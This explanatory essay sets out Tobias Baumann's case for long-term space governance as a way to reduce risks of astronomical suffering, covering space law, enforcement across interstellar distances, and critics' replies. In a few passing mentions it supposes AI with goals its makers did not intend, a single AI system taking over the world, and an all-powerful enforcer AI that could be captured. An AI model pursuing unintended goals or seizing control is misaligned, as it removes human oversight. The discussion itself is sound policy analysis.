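# Tobias Baumann's case for space governance as a way to reduce suffering risks

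## Suffering risks and the rules that now apply in space

Long-term space governance is the question of how the actors in a large-scale settlement of space would interact and make decisions. The term comes from Tobias Baumann, who argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2020 that people should agree on rules before such settlement begins, partly because war or lawlessness across many star systems could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. "Large-scale" means a vast number of planets, or even galaxies, rather than a mine on the Moon or an isolated outpost on Mars. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to find the most effective ways of helping others.

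Baumann is a former quantitative trader who later researched cooperation between AI systems at University College London. He writes in *About Me* that he founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Magnus Vinding. The Center is a small think tank whose main priority, according to its *About us* page, is to avoid futures with astronomical amounts of intense suffering, whether in people, animals or artificial minds.

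### What counts as a suffering risk

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) requires the suffering to exceed the current amount by several orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of a thousand or more. He accepts that factory farming therefore does not qualify, although meat production was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Under DiGiovanni's slightly different definition, the suffering must be significant relative to the long-term future as a whole. In a civilisation that filled a galaxy, a few thousand Earths' worth of suffering would meet Baumann's definition but might be too small a share of the whole to meet DiGiovanni's.

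Baumann sorts s-risks by how they would come about. An incidental s-risk arises when the efficient way to reach some goal causes suffering that nobody wanted. For example, a future AI system might run enormous numbers of simulated minds to learn about human psychology, and those minds might be able to suffer. In an agential s-risk, somebody means to do harm, as when one side in an escalating war threatens to bring about the worst outcome it can to make the other side yield. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. For example, the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure on Earth might be common on many planets.

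The last category, natural risks, excludes suffering that people cause. If settlers carried wildlife to other worlds while terraforming them (re-engineering them to be habitable), Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental. He worries least about natural risks, because nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. Rules might affect the other two categories, in which people or their successors make the decisions.

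Baumann describes all of these scenarios as informed guesses. A medieval scholar could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and the scenarios known today may likewise be only a small part of what is possible. He also warns that vivid examples tend to distract readers from duller ones and seem more representative than they are.

### Risk factors

Doctors cannot say which patient will have a heart attack next year, but they know that smoking and high blood pressure make one more likely, so both are worth treating. Baumann applies the same reasoning to the far future in *Risk factors for s-risks*, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog. He defines a risk factor as a condition that is not itself an s-risk but makes one more likely or more severe. The original 2019 version took the idea from disaster planning, where poor governance does not cause the disaster but adds to the damage by hampering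 the response. Baumann added the medical comparison in his 2022 revision.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Baumann has no cases to count. Doctors learned about smoking by following large numbers of patients, some of whom fell ill, but no s-risk has ever materialised. Baumann's factors rest on general reasoning and loose historical parallels, so they are better read as a checklist than as measured effects.

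Advanced technology is the first factor, and space colonisation is its most important application. One planet can hold only so much suffering, but a civilisation that spreads through the universe multiplies the number of sentient beings and therefore the possible number of victims. If ten thousand planets each held as much suffering as Earth does today, the total would be four orders of magnitude above the present one. That would meet Baumann's definition even if nobody behaved worse than people do now. Before Baumann's work, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) described colonisation, by humans or by AI with goals its makers did not intend, as a major risk of this kind.

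Baumann thinks colonisation raises the stakes, but he sees large potential benefits and does not conclude that it is bad by default. (He later had doubts about whether it will happen at all.) For the risk of human extinction, the order in which people invent things matters a great deal, since one dangerous device that arrives too early could kill everyone. But he thinks s-risks depend mostly on the long period after technology has matured, when every feasible device exists anyway. If that is right, governance can achieve little by holding back a particular invention, and more depends on who controls the technology and what restrains them.

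The second factor is a lack of prevention. Baumann thinks that people could avert most s-risks if they wanted to, and he gives several reasons why they might not. They may fail to see the danger in time, because humanity usually deals with problems as they arise, and some s-risks might be impossible to prevent once the suffering has started. They may see the danger but fear that slowing down would let competitors get ahead. Or the powerful may not care, particularly if the victims are animals or artificial minds. However, Baumann notes that more compassion could increase agential s-risks, presumably because a threat to cause suffering only works on someone who cares about that suffering.

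The third factor is conflict and hostility, which Baumann had split in 2019 into inadequate security and the polarisation of values. Security is inadequate when society cannot stop the minority of actors who want to do harm. The extreme case is a complete breakdown of the rule of law. Baumann draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes the present world as a "semi-anarchic default condition" with limited means of preventive policing and of global governance. When values are polarised, factions with nothing in common disregard one another's moral concerns and are more likely to escalate their quarrels. They also miss easy compromises. A group that cares a little about suffering might get an undemanding safeguard adopted, comparable to better stunning of animals before slaughter, but only if the other side is still willing to negotiate.

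The fourth factor, malevolent actors, is missing from the 2019 list. Baumann means powerful individuals with traits such as narcissism, psychopathy or sadism, and cites Hitler and Stalin. This factor overlaps with the third, since war and disorder give such people opportunities. But it would remain even in complete peace, because a sadist could rule a star system alone without any war.

### Distance and the advantage of defence

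Besides multiplying potential victims, space puts actors so far apart that nobody may be able to restrain a cruel one.

Military scholars often worry about technologies that favour attack, because if a first strike can safely disarm the enemy, each side has a reason to strike first, which makes peace fragile. In the Center on Long-Term Risk post, Baumann argues that a strong advantage for defence is also dangerous when it comes to s-risks, and "may even be a bigger concern". If nobody can successfully attack an actor, nobody can deter it. Suppose that several powers each hold a region of space, and that the distances between them make invasion hopeless. Each power's borders are safe, but the beings inside them have no protection from their own rulers, and no outside power can credibly threaten to intervene.

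Baumann thinks this arrangement is "not unlikely" if a civilisation with several centres of power spreads across the universe, because it may be very hard to attack anyone in another galaxy. His historical evidence is thin. He suggests that Stone Age ambushes favoured offence, that medieval castles and sieges favoured defence, and that modern warfare has shifted back towards offence, but he calls these vague impressions.

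This is a good argument against assuming that mutual invulnerability would be a good outcome. It is much less clear whether strong defence is worse overall. Strong defence would also prevent wars of conquest and shield decent societies from cruel ones, so it eases one part of the conflict factor while aggravating another. The balance depends on how many of the separate regions would be badly governed, which nobody knows. Regions that could still exchange messages might also restrain each other somewhat through trade or reputation rather than force, although a self-sufficient ruler could ignore both.

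Baumann concedes that the argument also no longer applies if one agent or government ends up controlling everything. He adds that the competing actors who came before such a power would still shape its character.

### How the factors combine

Baumann worries most about a world in which many of the factors occur together. He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a healthy part of society can make up for an unhealthy one, and each added factor removes one of these safeguards. If a society has advanced technology and little concern for suffering, a government that strikes fair compromises might still protect the victims, since those compromises would give some weight even to a low level of concern. If a society is bitterly polarised but lacks advanced technology, the possible harm stays limited.

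A toy calculation shows how this could work, though Baumann offers no such model. If each factor independently doubled the risk, a world with one factor would have twice the baseline risk, and a world with all four would have sixteen times the baseline. The real numbers are unknown, but whatever they are, removing one factor does the most good where the others are present. Baumann suggests that enforcing a few basic rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming others or threatening to do so, would plausibly prevent the worst outcomes even among people who disagree about nearly everything and take little care to avoid s-risks. This is the framework's most useful claim for anyone who doubts that humanity will agree on its values before it leaves the solar system.

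### The law as it stands

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the oldest of the existing rules for space and still the most important. It binds well over a hundred states, including the United States, Russia and China, though any party can leave on a year's notice. The treaty bars states from appropriating outer space or any celestial body, whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also bars them from stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, and requires each state to authorise and continually supervise what its own companies and citizens do in space.

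The treaty is much less clear about resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle the matter by declaring the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and committing its parties to set up an international regime to govern mining once it was about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty states belong to the agreement, and none of the three leading space powers does. By contrast, the US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own and sell whatever they extract from an asteroid or another celestial body, while disclaiming sovereignty over the body itself. This is usually compared to fishing, where a trawler's crew can own the catch without owning the sea. Critics reply that the treaty forbids appropriation "by any other means", and that mining an asteroid until nothing is left seems to be a form of appropriation.

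The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners launched in 2020, adopt the American position in that argument. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and they accept "safety zones" around one another's operations, where visitors are to coordinate in advance. The Accords are not legally binding, and NASA (2026) calls them a practical set of principles for cooperation among the nations in its Artemis programme. Support is growing quickly. Albania became the 73rd signatory on 21 September 2026, and the total had reached 78 by 28 October, when NASA welcomed Vietnam.

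Little of this would carry over to large-scale space colonisation. The Accords deal with places such as the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. The treaty relies on governments on Earth to supervise their own nationals, but a message to a settlement at the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive, and a reply would take just as long. A settlement that had become independent of its parent state would have no supervisor. The existing rules also do not provide for the welfare of animals or artificial minds, the beings Baumann expects others to neglect.

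### Is it worth working on?

A gap in the law is not necessarily worth working on. Baumann's readers in effective altruism compare problems by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far effort can help) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). Many of them also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a top priority. DiGiovanni divides this view into the moral claim that future beings matter and will probably make up the large majority of all who ever live, and the factual claim that people today can predictably benefit them.

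S-risks rate highly on importance almost by definition, although DiGiovanni cautions that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. How much priority they get depends partly on ethics. Someone who thinks preventing intense suffering comes before creating happiness will rank them near the top, while someone who expects the future to be wonderful may prefer to focus on preventing extinction.

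Tractability is the hard test, and it depends on the factual part of longtermism. Events that nobody can foresee might cancel or reverse the effect of an action taken now, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. DiGiovanni's best answer is to look for persistent states, conditions that the world could enter fairly soon and then not leave for a very long time. To nudge the world towards the better of two such states, one needs to predict only the next few decades. This works only if one can tell which state is better, which DiGiovanni grants may be very difficult.

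Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually pick the most effective opportunities. Neglectedness is easy to overstate, since diplomats and space lawyers who have never heard of s-risks may already be doing some of the useful work for other reasons. But very little work deliberately addresses space and s-risks. The Center has a staff equivalent to about three full-time people. In late 2026 it was trying to raise $100,000 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance, and it published this appeal alongside the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essay contest* on space expansion and future suffering.

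## The 2020 essay: why settle the rules early, and which rules

Baumann made his case for early rules in *Space governance is important, tractable and neglected*, which he posted to the forum on 7 January 2020. He wrote for longtermists in general, and most of the argument would work just as well for someone whose main hope is that space will hold a great many happy people. It runs roughly as follows:

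1. The stakes are vast. The Milky Way alone contains at least 100 billion planets, and there are hundreds of billions of galaxies.
2. The possible outcomes differ enormously. If the main powers compromise, space has enough resources to give almost everyone a very good result. If they go to war, they could inflict horrors on one another on a cosmic scale.
3. Rules that people adopt early may last, or may shape whatever replaces them.
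4. Once settlers have spread out, distance may make it difficult or impossible to enforce an agreement on them.
5. Agreements may therefore hold only if the founders of each colony build monitoring and enforcement into it from the outset.
6. So the best course is to agree on fair rules before colonisation begins.

Baumann mentions s-risks when he explains why preventing war in space is a top priority, and again when he rejects a system in which owners may do as they please with their territory. He also gives a reason for clearer rules that has little to do with the far future. The present legal ambiguity might tempt countries to race for resources without regard for the risks, so resolving it might make a war between great powers less likely.

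Steps 3 and 5 depend on each other. A rule that nobody in the colony can enforce would probably lapse at the distances in step 4, so a treaty's text alone would not make early rules last. The settlers would need to take a working means of enforcement with them, and the main use of a treaty would be to make sure they did.

In Baumann's ideal scenario, humanity would first reach a fair compromise between everyone's values and then settle space accordingly. He concedes that this would require a massive improvement in governance on Earth, which is arguably unrealistic in the foreseeable future.

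### Would early rules last?

Baumann answers two objections. The first is that transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) may arrive fairly soon and may itself set off large-scale colonisation. Powerful AI systems might not obey laws as people do, and they might override anything diplomats agree on now. On this view, longtermists should work on AI instead.

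Baumann replies that laws and forms of governance may last a long time, or that early choices may constrain later ones. He sees at least a significant chance that present institutions will stay relevant or set a direct precedent, particularly if the transition to advanced AI is gradual and involves many actors. He adds that similar objections apply to many attempts to improve the far future, and he does not claim that space governance matters more than work on AI.

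This reply shows only that early rules might last. Anyone choosing between projects needs to know how likely that is. The vast stakes in step 1 do not help them choose, because work on AI has the same stakes. The Outer Space Treaty is somewhat encouraging, since it has lasted for more than half a century while spaceflight changed a great deal. But states have run the world throughout that time. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, for example, another state, Russia, took over its place in the treaty. If a single AI system suddenly took over the world, it might have no use for the treaty.

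Readers on the forum had similar doubts that did not depend on AI. One commenter compared early space rules with the treaties the United States made with Native American peoples. The two sides often lived in relative peace until the settlers or the government wanted some resource badly enough, and then the stronger side invented treaty violations or used force. As a counterexample, the same commenter said that governments often respect the laws of war at least nominally and make some effort to punish offenders, although the most powerful usually escape punishment.

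The two cases differ in whether the wronged party can retaliate. The laws of war survive partly because each army fears for its own prisoners, whereas Native peoples lost the power to punish the US government for breaking its promises. The beings Baumann expects others to neglect, animals and artificial minds, would be weaker still, since they would probably not be parties to the agreement. The laws of war are therefore an encouraging precedent for rules on how space powers treat one another, but a much less encouraging one for rules on what each power does within its own territory.

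Another commenter observed that early settlements would depend heavily on Earth, much as the International Space Station does, so Earth could control them. Later, distance would make both aid and coercion harder, and the colonies would probably become independent. The commenter doubted that anyone today could influence that later period, because such a different one has to come first.

In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Jacob Haqq-Misra (2023) gives physical reasons to expect this change. People in space must manufacture even the air they breathe. Settlers on Mars could rely partly on deliveries from Earth, which is closest about every twenty-six months, but a mission to another star would have to be self-sufficient. He also thinks message delays may force such missions to make some decisions for themselves. An interstellar colony's dependent period therefore more or less ends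 at launch. That makes it harder to influence the colony later, but also supports Baumann's view that the founders should set up any enforcement before they leave.

### How long the decision can wait

The other objection is that people today don't need to decide. If large-scale settlement is far off, wiser and better-informed successors, human or artificial, could work out how to govern it. Baumann answers that settlement might begin within the next few centuries, and that agreements may become unenforceable once it has begun.

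This gives people a deadline but not necessarily a reason to start now. The successors could meet the deadline themselves, unless the first settlers leave before they arrive or an agreement takes a very long time to reach. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, cites forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that give a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission and a one in four chance of a launch by 2116. Stone adds that such missions may come before a superintelligent AI that shares human aims, so somebody may have to hold them back. A more ordinary reason to start early, given by one of Baumann's readers, is that the need for rules may become obvious suddenly, and politicians in a hurry would do better with proposals that have survived a long debate than with an emergency measure that becomes permanent.

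The deadline may also be less strict than Baumann suggests. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 43 years to reach a star 4.3 light years away. A later ship at half the speed of light would need less than nine, so it could leave 34 years after the first and still arrive at about the same time, bringing the rules with it. Stone thinks catching up this way would probably work. The research group Forethought disagrees in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower an enforcer that set out too late. Both could be right, since it should be possible to overtake a few slow pioneers, but probably not thousands of ships already moving at close to the speed of light.

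### The politics of an agreement

Baumann thinks the ways to improve space governance are fairly clear. People could work out which rules they want, then shape expert opinion or lobby for laws and international conventions. He is less sure how well this would work, because the main space powers often have competing interests and quarrels over unrelated matters could block an agreement.

Baumann hopes to "pull the rope sideways", which means pushing for something that no side in existing political disputes is resisting. Governments mostly compete over short-term issues, so they may not much mind which rules they agree to for other stars. Companies and campaigners also seemed to have fairly small interests in space in 2020, and influence is easier to gain before strong vested interests form. But he admits that if few people have anything to lose from long-term rules, governments may also have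 little interest in discussing them.

The history of agreements on the sea, Antarctica and the Moon is discouraging. Based on it, Haqq-Misra expects some or all of the major space powers to oppose any new organisation with authority over their activities, and some to refuse any compulsory sharing of resources. Haqq-Misra also expects too few of them to sign new space treaties for those treaties to matter. The United States, for example, has stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, which set up an international authority over mining on the deep seabed.

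He calls these expectations a working hypothesis. His examples also concern places that states already use or hope to exploit, so states might be more relaxed about other stars. If he is right, Baumann's preferred route through international conventions is unlikely to work. A less ambitious route might be available. Much of maritime law began as common practice that states only later wrote down, and Haqq-Misra thinks space law could develop the same way, in which case the habits of the first missions might matter more than any conference.

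Baumann knew of nobody doing systematic work on the long-term questions of space governance. The United Nations has a Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, but he had the impression that such bodies mostly dealt with short-term issues. In *Space governance*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours judges that many aspects of the field look significantly less neglected than the other problems it prioritises. This does not contradict Baumann, because a field can have many experts on satellites and almost none on governing other star systems.

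### The trouble with unrestricted ownership

Baumann most wants to avoid an arrangement in which each actor owns a part of space and can do anything there. He thinks it may well emerge by default, and he grants that it would arguably suit commercial interests. *Celestial Anarchy*, a paper on property rights in space, supports him on commercial interests. People on Earth have enforced property rights privately where no state did, and the paper concludes that they could do the same in space, so commerce there would flourish without a sovereign.

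Private enforcement works when each side can hurt the other, for instance by refusing to trade, but a being whose owner torments it has nothing to withhold. Secure property rights would protect the owner and not the victim, a danger Baumann had already seen in borders that nobody can attack. He therefore wants a "cosmic rule of law", with enough outside control to stop bad actors from causing a lot of harm.

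Having many colonies adds to the problem. Forethought argues that even if any one star system is very unlikely to go badly wrong, some are bound to if there are enough of them. If each colony had a one in a million chance of turning cruel, ten million colonies would include ten cruel ones on average. Each could be an s-risk if it held enough victims.

### One colony under three sets of rules

Baumann offers three alternatives to unrestricted ownership, which he calls first-pass ideas. All three depend on somebody being able to enforce the rules.

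Suppose a colony 4.3 light years away, about the distance of the nearest star, begins to run painful experiments on artificial minds. Earth learns of this after 4.3 years at the earliest. If Earth immediately orders the colony to stop, the order arrives 8.6 years after the experiments began. A ship that leaves at the same time and travels at a tenth of light speed arrives about 47 years after they began. For a colony D light years away and a ship moving at a fraction v of light speed, the total wait is D + D/v years, or 11D at a tenth of light speed. The real wait would be longer, because this leaves no time for debate, building the ship, or speeding up and slowing down. On a strict reading of the Outer Space Treaty that Haqq-Misra discusses, the ship could not carry weapons.

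Baumann's first idea is to combine property rights with a veto. The colonists would own their star system, but others could stop any use of it that enough of them considered malicious. If the voters all lived on Earth and decided immediately, the veto would reach the colony after 8.6 years. If they lived in settlements fifty light years from the colony, the news would take fifty years to reach them and their votes another fifty to come back. The test of malice is also too narrow. The experimenters want data and bear the minds no ill will, so voters might reasonably decide that the experiments aren't malicious.

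Another possibility is to grant rights to use certain resources in certain ways, but no territory. A central authority might have to approve each use, much as builders on Earth need planning permission. The decision would then come before the harm. The colonists would have to describe the experiments and wait 8.6 years for an answer, and the authority could refuse. But they would wait just as long for approval of harmless projects, and dishonest colonists would start without asking. Earth would then face the same 47-year wait. States have also been reluctant to accept new authorities over them, and this plan needs a powerful one.

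Finally, space could be a commons that many stakeholders control together, perhaps democratically. The colonists could then no longer claim that the experiments were their own business. However, a vote would take as long as a veto and might not help the victims. Democracies on Earth permit factory farming, and the artificial minds would be safe only if they could vote or enough voters cared about them. The leading space powers have also not accepted the Moon Agreement's principle of common heritage.

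These plans differ in who makes the decision, but under any of them a defiant colony could continue for about 47 years unless someone on the spot could stop it. A local enforcer could begin responding on the first day.

The case for local enforcement is very strong at greater distances. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years from Earth. If mistreatment began there, an order from Earth would arrive roughly 5 million years later, and a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would arrive after 27.5 million years. Forethought notes that empires on Earth have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to even the nearest star would take about seventeen times as long. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*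 (2014), a paper about looking for alien societies, puts the limit of an interstellar conqueror's reach at one "light-lifetime", the distance light travels in a lifetime. That is eighty light years for someone who lives to eighty, while our galaxy is about a hundred thousand light years across.

Baumann leaves the design of a local enforcer open. Forethought has since sketched one. Every ship leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", that stays more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would enforce a short universal code, including a ban on creating astronomical suffering, and stop any ship from leaving for another star without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. In the example, the nightwatchman would detect the experiments and, if the code covered them, end them without waiting for word from Earth.

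### Control and tyranny

An enforcer that no colony can resist would also be an ideal tool for a tyrant. The 2020 essay has little on this danger, but Baumann took it up three months later with David Althaus in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann 2020). They imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient advanced AI and the means to live forever. Such a ruler might gain control of Earth and eventually of the observable universe, with nobody left to restrain any sadistic tendencies. Totalitarians could also capture institutions that others created to stop the misuse of dangerous technology, as 80,000 Hours points out in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

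*Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), an essay on what starships could do for human thought, raises the possibility that independent colonies founded as liberal democracies will slide into dictatorship. It asks whether anyone should try to prevent this or whether the colonies' independence should always be respected. But if the colonies are separate, one can become a dictatorship without the others doing so. As a crude calculation, suppose that one colony in a hundred would turn cruel if left alone, and that a universal enforcer would prevent all of these cases unless a sadist captured it, in which case every colony would suffer. The enforcer would then reduce the expected number of cruel colonies only if the chance of capture was below one in a hundred. Someone who especially fears the worst outcomes would want that chance to be much lower.

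Supporters of strong enforcement accept much of this. Stone admits that a governance system nobody could overthrow or avoid has "very authoritarian vibes". Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, and warns that a bug common to every copy would endanger every colony at once. Such guarantees don't exist yet, and until they do, the reasons for building enforcement into colonies are also reasons to delay sending them.

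### Research and careers

Baumann presents his proposals as a starting point and gives priority to further research. He suggests compiling an overview of possible systems, evaluating them from the standpoint of s-risks and other perspectives, and asking how realistic each one is given what the various parties want. He also suggests connecting the long-term questions with existing debates in space law. Finally, he wants research on whether and how anyone could enforce rules in a technologically advanced civilisation that spans galaxies. That question should probably come first, because even a fair system is of little use if nobody can enforce it.

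One reader suspected that the field needed advocacy more than research. Another replied that nobody yet knew which rules to advocate, and that existing experts probably wouldn't try to write laws that could withstand vastly better technology. A third suggested looking for lessons in the history of colonies and frontiers, which would be a good way to test the comparison with the broken treaties.

For a career in space governance, Baumann recommended studying political science, international relations and law, with a focus on space. Graduates might work in universities, governments, think tanks, international organisations or private space companies, though he had not looked at the options in detail. He did not think many effective altruists should take this path, but considered it potentially very promising for the few with a passion for the subject.

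## Baumann's later doubts and the response of others

In May 2020, four months after his essay, Baumann published *Thoughts on space colonisation*, which considers whether people would want to settle space on a large scale. The essay had barely touched this question. He distinguishes the ability to settle space from the willingness to do so. Technology may eventually provide the ability, but people will go in large numbers only if the benefits justify the cost.

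He compares the settlement of the Americas with that of Antarctica. The voyage to the Americas was expensive but not prohibitively so, and the land was about as hospitable as Europe. Europeans went for "God, gold, and glory", and many simply hoped to make their fortune. Even so, settlement was slow. Some colonies failed, and far more people emigrated in the nineteenth century than in earlier ones. Antarctica costs about as much to reach, and aeroplanes have made the journey much cheaper. Yet two centuries after its discovery it has only a few research stations, because hardly anyone wants to live there.

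Baumann thinks space is like Antarctica but worse, because Antarctica at least has normal gravity and breathable air. He also argues that humanity is not short of land, since there is unused land within thirty miles of central London in every direction. People compete for land close to valuable resources and existing infrastructure, and a colony is by definition not close to any infrastructure.

If space is like Antarctica, that is also a reason to negotiate early, which Baumann doesn't mention. In 1959 twelve states signed a treaty that froze territorial claims in Antarctica, and a later agreement banned mining there. The treaty doesn't explain why the continent is empty, since the climate had kept settlers away long before. But it suggests that governments find it easier to agree on rules for a place that few people want.

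Baumann allows for some exceptions. Future people might want to create as many happy beings as possible, as some effective altruists already do. Economic competition might become "Malthusian", pressuring everyone to produce more offspring, digital copies of themselves or worker robots until land ran short. AGIs, meaning AI systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might have uses for the matter and energy in space, which they could collect without many people living there. Baumann notes, though, that mining and energy production are a small part of today's economy.

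Very advanced AI might also make other planets pleasant to live on at little cost. Baumann suspects that this picture of a "godlike AI" is too idealised and that ordinary economic limits will still apply. If he is wrong, the widespread reluctance that has kept Antarctica empty might do little to prevent space settlement. 80,000 Hours describes small, fast probes that could build a settlement from stored blueprints and then build more probes. The probes could operate in the cold, and a single determined group could launch them even if almost no one else wanted to settle space.

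### What the doubts do to the 2020 case

Baumann told a reader of the January essay that he had become more sceptical about large-scale settlement happening soon. He still had doubts three years later in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where he called Mars a barren wasteland and wondered what the point of going there would be. The interviewer suggested that settlers could keep humanity going if an asteroid or supervolcano devastated Earth. Baumann replied that a bunker in Antarctica might do just as well, and that the need for a refuge is a reason to build one outpost, not to colonise every planet.

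Baumann did not rule out space colonisation, however, and he still saw a case for focusing on it. A civilisation spread across many stars might be a million or a billion times larger than ours. If such a future has a one in a thousand chance of happening and would be a million times larger than the present, its expected scale is still a thousand times that of the present. Baumann acknowledged that this argument was in tension with his doubts.

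A long delay before settlement weakens the argument much more than a low probability does. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty has an even chance of surviving each century. It has a one in four chance of still being in force if settlement begins in two hundred years, but only about one in a thousand if settlement begins in a thousand years. The longer delay makes the treaty roughly 250 times less likely to matter, although the stakes are just as large. Real treaties don't decay this regularly, and a defunct one may still influence its successor. But 80,000 Hours also worries that later decisions will erase the effects of early efforts. It cites the US Constitution, which has survived while the population grew more than a hundredfold, but warns that constitutions rarely last that long.

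Even settling Mars may be slow. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Joseph Gottlieb takes a hundred years as the minimum for building a Martian colony that could feed a million people. Baumann's doubts therefore weaken the case for drafting treaties now but only slightly reduce the importance of space governance. They also weaken his point about enforcement less, because a colony's founders would have to build enforcement in from the start, whenever they left.

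The May post also affects what the rules should cover. Baumann concludes that the danger comes from having the technology to cause suffering on a vast scale, regardless of whether anyone settles space or how many humans there are. People with no wish to live in space could still use its resources to create sentient beings, and might be more inclined to do so if nobody had another use for those resources. Wild animals or artificial life might also be much cheaper to spread than humans. He does expect some harms, such as factory farming, to grow with the human population.

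A treaty that only divided up territory would therefore not address much of the danger. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth, as 80,000 Hours points out, so solar-powered computers in space could have vastly more energy than humanity uses today. If such computers can run minds that suffer, an s-risk might arise without anyone leaving the solar system. That is worrying because it could happen sooner than interstellar settlement, but it would also be easier to police, since messages take minutes or hours between planets and years between stars.

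Baumann's own organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, does not list space governance among its main interventions. Its research agenda names four areas: moral advocacy, shaping powerful new technology, reducing malevolence and better politics. The agenda is not meant to be exhaustive, so the omission is weak evidence of a change of mind, especially as the Center's late-2026 fundraising appeal covers space governance. Some of the listed work would help in space anyway. For example, keeping sadists out of power should make cruel space colonies less likely, whatever laws govern territory there.

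### The rise and decline of a small field

Others had meanwhile taken up the idea. Fin Moorhouse wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of space governance in February 2022, after talking to Baumann and others. That year 80,000 Hours rated the subject a "potential highest priority area". It now labels it "Sometimes recommended", explaining that it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities here than in its top priorities.

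Moorhouse adds a reason to think long-term agreements might be achievable. Any one nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to exist in the distant future, so its government should care less about gains that far off. It might give up a claim to other stars just to look cooperative. This is plausible, but a promise that requires no sacrifice from a government today may not bind its successors once the stars are within reach, and Moorhouse leaves open whether such agreements would last. He also warns that early rules could lock in a worse system than later generations would have chosen. This warning applies mainly to lobbying for particular laws and much less to exploratory research.

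Two organisations appeared around the same time: the Space Futures Initiative and the Center for Space Governance (2022), a non-profit that set out to map the field and solve its greatest challenges. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose money had supported many effective altruist projects, including the Space Futures Initiative, collapsed. An Effective Altruism Forum contributor later recalled that space governance had been briefly trendy in the movement, and had the impression that many of the people involved had since moved to AI safety or s-risks.

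The same contributor still considered the work important, but argued that it was a speciality rather than a cause in its own right. Experts in space governance can help reduce s-risks or the danger of a great-power war, just as experts in international policy can help prevent wars or pandemics. This view fits Baumann's argument quite well, since he valued space governance largely for what it might prevent.

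A commenter who expected to have a say in research grants was harsher. The commenter wrote that everyone involved in space already knows anti-satellite weapons are a terrible idea, and states have tested them anyway. In the commenter's view, the field lacks coordination and enforcement, and more awareness will not supply either. This argument is persuasive for Earth orbit, where armed forces want the weapons, but less so for other star systems, because governments have few interests there yet and nobody has worked out what to ask of them.

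80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, counting academics, government agencies and corporate strategists. It thinks fewer than five of them, or at most about one per cent, do research from a longtermist perspective, perhaps the equivalent of one full-time person. These are the latest estimates available, but the head counts may date from 2022, while other figures in the profile run to mid-2025.

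Legal scholars have taken up questions closer to Baumann's since 2020. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, a recent essay in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, calls for new institutions to handle risks that involve several planets or other celestial bodies, including conflict between future settlements. It cites a large space company whose terms of service declare Mars a "free planet" where no government on Earth has authority. But its detailed examples are about biological contamination and asteroids, such as a mining company accidentally putting an asteroid on course for a planet while steering it into a convenient orbit. Baumann can no longer say that nobody works on long-term institutions, but very few people seem to be asking how those institutions would protect animals or artificial minds.

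### Governance or restraint

Some critics think that no institution could make large-scale settlement safe. The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued this in a 2018 paper and in the magazine Nautilus. Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would evolve and modify their bodies and minds until they became separate species with separate cultures. They would struggle to understand one another and might doubt that the others were conscious. Each species would arm itself in case the others attacked, and would see the others' weapons as a threat. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

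On Earth, the usual remedy is a state strong enough to keep order, which Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan. Torres thinks a cosmic Leviathan would fail because its police would arrive decades or millennia too late. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because a victim might not know which of billions of possible attackers to punish, and a sufficiently powerful weapon might leave nobody to retaliate. Torres concludes that "every second of delayed colonization" is immensely desirable.

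Unlike Torres, Baumann worries that defence could be so strong that nobody could reach a tyrant in a distant galaxy. The wars Torres describes are the main danger if attack is easy across such distances, but if it is nearly impossible, those wars mostly disappear and the unreachable tyrants remain. A local enforcer built into each colony might help in both cases, and Torres's objection about slow police does not apply to it.

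John Danaher doubts that isolated colonies would fight. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), he asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing if the two sides share no resources and rarely communicate. He thinks crowding on Earth might be more dangerous. His argument is a good reply to the claim that colonies would fight over resources, but it is weaker against the fear of a surprise attack, because a colony that hears little from its neighbours cannot easily tell whether they are arming.

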